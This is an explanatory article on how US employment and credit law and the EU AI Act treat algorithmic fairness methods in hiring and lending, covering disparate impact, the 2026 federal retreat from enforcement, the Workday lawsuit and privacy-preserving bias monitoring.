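US employment law forbids employers from setting different test cutoffs by race or sex. It also lets rejected applicants challenge a single cutoff if it excludes one group more often and the employer has no good reason for it. The law is unsettled on whether an employer may use race or sex to train a rule that does not then use them as inputs. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on unintended discrimination, but private plaintiffs and states can still bring claims. In the European Union, developers may use sensitive data to correct bias before a system goes on the market, but have much less freedom afterwards.

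### One job, two kinds of liability

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group and that the employer can't justify. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

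Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups apply for a job, and the employer considers three rules.

| Rule | Selected from a | Selected from b | Ratio | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score of at least 70 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | Disparate impact |
| At least 70 in group a, 64 in group b | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | Disparate treatment |
| Test and work sample combined, one cutoff | 48 | 42 | 0.88 | Lower on both counts |

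Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so an employer who uses the first rule risks a lawsuit. The second rule removes the disparity, but it rejects an applicant from group a who scored 67 and accepts one from group b with the same score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex.

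The ratio compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, so a policy can satisfy equalized odds and still look suspect. The earlier policy selected 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, but its overall selection rates were 50% and 32%, a ratio of 0.64. The employer would have to argue that the difference reflects how many people in each group can do the job.

### Business necessity and the less discriminatory alternative

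The 1991 Act sets out three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its legitimate aims with less adverse effect. In the example, the third rule could be such an alternative.

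Missing outcomes complicate the last two steps. If an employer hired few low scorers, a test that works well among all applicants may seem to predict little among employees. The 1978 guidelines call for employers to report any statistical correction for this restricted range of scores. The applicant has to defend a rule that would select people whose performance nobody has observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops a statistical test for better policies and warns that findings about whether an alternative exists may be wrong because of missing outcomes.

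In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, interpreted all three steps in employers' favour. Under its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business reason for using them. The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that the alternative would be equally effective, taking its cost into account. If reasonable people could disagree about the cost or effectiveness, the employer's choice stands.

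With selective labels, that last point could decide many cases. The effectiveness of a rule that selects previously rejected people is nearly always debatable, and often only the employer could find out how well it works, by hiring some of them.

Critics can point out that the statute does not contain the words "equally effective". The Office adds them in brackets, relying partly on *Wards Cove*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 June 1989. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before. Courts can also disagree with the Office's opinion because, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, it binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that asked for it.

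### Auditing, training and deciding

Methods for learning fair policies differ in when they use race or sex, and this difference matters more legally than which fairness criterion they are designed to meet.

| Use of race or sex | Examples | Position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a policy | Estimating a gap in true positive rates by weighting, predicted outcomes or bounds | Measuring is generally lawful, but some responses to the result are not |
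| Training a rule that does not take group as an input | Jia and colleagues' linear rules; FairPol with action fairness; score weights whose contributions to the racial gap cancel out | Unsettled |
| Deciding about a person | Hardt and colleagues' selection probabilities for each group; Blum and colleagues' promotion rules; separate cutoffs; inputs adjusted by race | Usually disparate treatment |

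If an employer uses two cutoffs to achieve counterfactual fairness, that use belongs in the last row. Including group in a propensity model belongs in one of the first two rows, because the model corrects the old records and does not score new applicants. The exploring model that Li and colleagues tested in hiring can avoid all three uses, because it also works without data on race, ethnicity or gender.

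The dispute over training depends on how *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) applies. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer may take such a race-based step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A fairness constraint that shapes next year's rule looks more like designing a test than like discarding results that people have already earned.

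The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees, arguing that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, a rule trained under demographic parity could be unlawful even if it does not use race as an input. The Office cites a 2026 voting-rights decision about government action and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither settles what a private employer may do when it trains a model.

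### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department says its June 2026 opinion helps carry out that order. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The EEOC also voted that month to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

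Title VII is still in force. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. An employer that drops its audits because it no longer expects the EEOC to enforce the rules could still face a lawsuit from its applicants.

In July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending a 1966 requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and burdensome to collect, and says they may even promote discrimination. Ending the requirement would make it harder to spot firms with unusual workforces. But the reports count employees, not applicants, so they could never show a firm's selection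 rates, let alone its true positive rates.

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. A lender may not count race or sex for or against a borrower when it assesses creditworthiness, so separate cutoffs by race are disparate treatment here too. Regulation B also used to recognize disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July removed that test, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

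The same rule restricts special-purpose credit programs, which had given lenders a lawful way to design loans for groups that would otherwise lack credit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the rule practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders. Lenders therefore face less legal risk than before if they ignore a disparity, and more if they use race to correct it. NCLC also describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the rule.

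Lenders still face other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims, with safeguards against liability based only on a statistical disparity. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages. So a lender that wants to audit a personal-loan model often has to guess race from names and addresses. Errors in those guesses make the audit more uncertain, as does not knowing how refused applicants would have repaid.

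### Courts and the Constitution

The main limit on how a court treats defendants is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Title VII, which covers employment, doesn't apply. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has held that unequal effects alone do not violate equal protection. A defendant therefore usually can't succeed in challenging a race-blind risk score by showing that it wrongly rates more Black people as high-risk.

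A score that uses race faces *strict scrutiny*, which means the government must show that using race is necessary for a compelling interest, such as remedying specific, identified violations of the law. The inputs that Arnold and colleagues adjusted by race would have to pass this test. Their evidence is an average gap in scores across a city, which does not identify a particular violation, so a court might well reject the adjustment. The version that uses race only to choose the weights is more likely to be upheld, but a court could still scrutinize its purpose.

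The standard for sex is less strict than the standard for race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS, which takes sex into account, because including sex made it more accurate. The defendant based his challenge on due process, not equal protection, so the case doesn't show that every adjustment by sex is constitutional.

### State and city rules on automated hiring

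Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since October 2025, California's rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and have made bias testing relevant to an employer's defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a substitute for a protected attribute. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

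New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. A firm can calculate these without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes the law practical to apply. But the audit can't show whether equally qualified people have equal chances, and the law sets no minimum ratio between groups.

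### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, though not the employer, acted as employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. On 16 May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim. Four plaintiffs who joined Mobley reported applying for hundreds of jobs through Workday and being rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Morgan's *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law go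 ahead in June 2026.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says it made none of the decisions, each customer configures the tools, and for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

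Workday's defence now relies partly on missing data. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it. Knowing the plaintiffs' own ages would not be enough, because a comparison also needs data on younger applicants.

Workday also argues that plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features doubled the rejection rate for older applicants.

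The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. The opinion is therefore little help to Workday against the collective age claim, though Workday could cite it against the proposed race and sex classes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems for selecting job applicants and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and monitor the systems after release. An organisation that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must generally examine the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

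The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed letting more organisations process sensitive data to correct bias. A provider's deadline and permissions depend on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

Under the 2024 text, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not class sex as sensitive data, so providers face more restrictions on using ethnicity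 than on using sex.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that this permission covers training, validation and test data, but not monitoring after release. A firm needs a basis in the GDPR for monitoring, and the only plausible one is explicit, freely given consent. Employers generally can't rely on consent because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. A provider therefore has to look for discrimination in a running system without an easy lawful way to learn who belongs to which group.

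Permission to process data does not include permission to favour a group. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates, provided that individual circumstances can override it. In 2000, it rejected a Swedish rule that gave preference to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. Separate cutoffs by sex would usually resemble the Swedish rule. An algorithm that passes a fairness test can still be unlawful, as He and colleagues point out, because courts ask whether a disadvantage serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

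### Monitoring without pooling sensitive data

He and colleagues worked with InfoJobs, a recruitment platform with over 10 million candidates, to design a way around the consent problem. An independent third party asks candidates for their sensitive data only after the candidates have learned their results. The platform keeps its hiring data, and it and the third party calculate fairness measures together without showing each other anyone's record.

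They do this with *multi-party computation*. In a simple form, a computer splits each value into random-looking parts. If 1 means that a candidate belongs to a minority, one party might receive 37 and the other −36. Neither party can learn anything from its number alone. Each party then adds up its parts for all candidates, and they combine only the totals to learn how many candidates belong to the minority. Counting how many of them were successful takes further exchanges, because the computers have to multiply each candidate's group value by the decision. Unlike methods that protect privacy by adding noise, this gives exact results, which helps when there are few candidates.

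The data may be unrepresentative even if the arithmetic is exact. He and colleagues warn that distrust may leave samples sparse and biased, and asking applicants for their data after they learn the result could make this worse. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 applicants in group a and 20 of 100 in group b. In both groups, 60% of successful applicants and 30% of rejected ones agree to share their data. The measured selection rates are then 57% and 33%, which gives a ratio of 0.58 instead of the true 0.50. A bigger difference in willingness between successful and rejected applicants could hide more of the gap.

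If only one member of a minority applied, the group's selection rate reveals that person's result, even if the calculation is secure. When a group has only a few members, chance alone can produce a large gap in selection rates, so the platform wants recommendations on how many candidates a valid comparison needs. It also needs a clear definition of "qualified" before it can measure equal opportunity, and encryption cannot provide the missing data on how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

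### Is group-aware design discrimination or its remedy?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and that if employers are liable for those differences, they will protect themselves by adjusting results by race, at the expense of individuals who did nothing wrong. Its main example, *Ricci*, is a good one because the firefighters had prepared for an exam that the city then threw out.

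Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, replies that disparate impact makes employers check whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Her argument is especially strong for learned policies, because a model trained on managers' biased ratings can repeat their bias without anyone at the firm intending it. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would rarely apply in such a case.

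The two sides also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. In the earlier hiring example, group b's scores were three points lower on average because its members had received less coaching, which had no bearing on the job. Supporters of an adjustment would say that a 62 from group b should count like a 65 from group a, and that a single cutoff treats equally skilled applicants differently. Opponents would answer that a member of group b who had an expensive tutor would get the same three points. They would say this means judging that person by the group's average, which the law on disparate treatment was meant to stop.

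Replacing the test with a work sample that coaching can't improve would answer both complaints. The employer would apply one standard to everyone and would no longer reward tutoring. It should also document that the work sample predicts performance better, because that gives it a race-neutral reason for the change.
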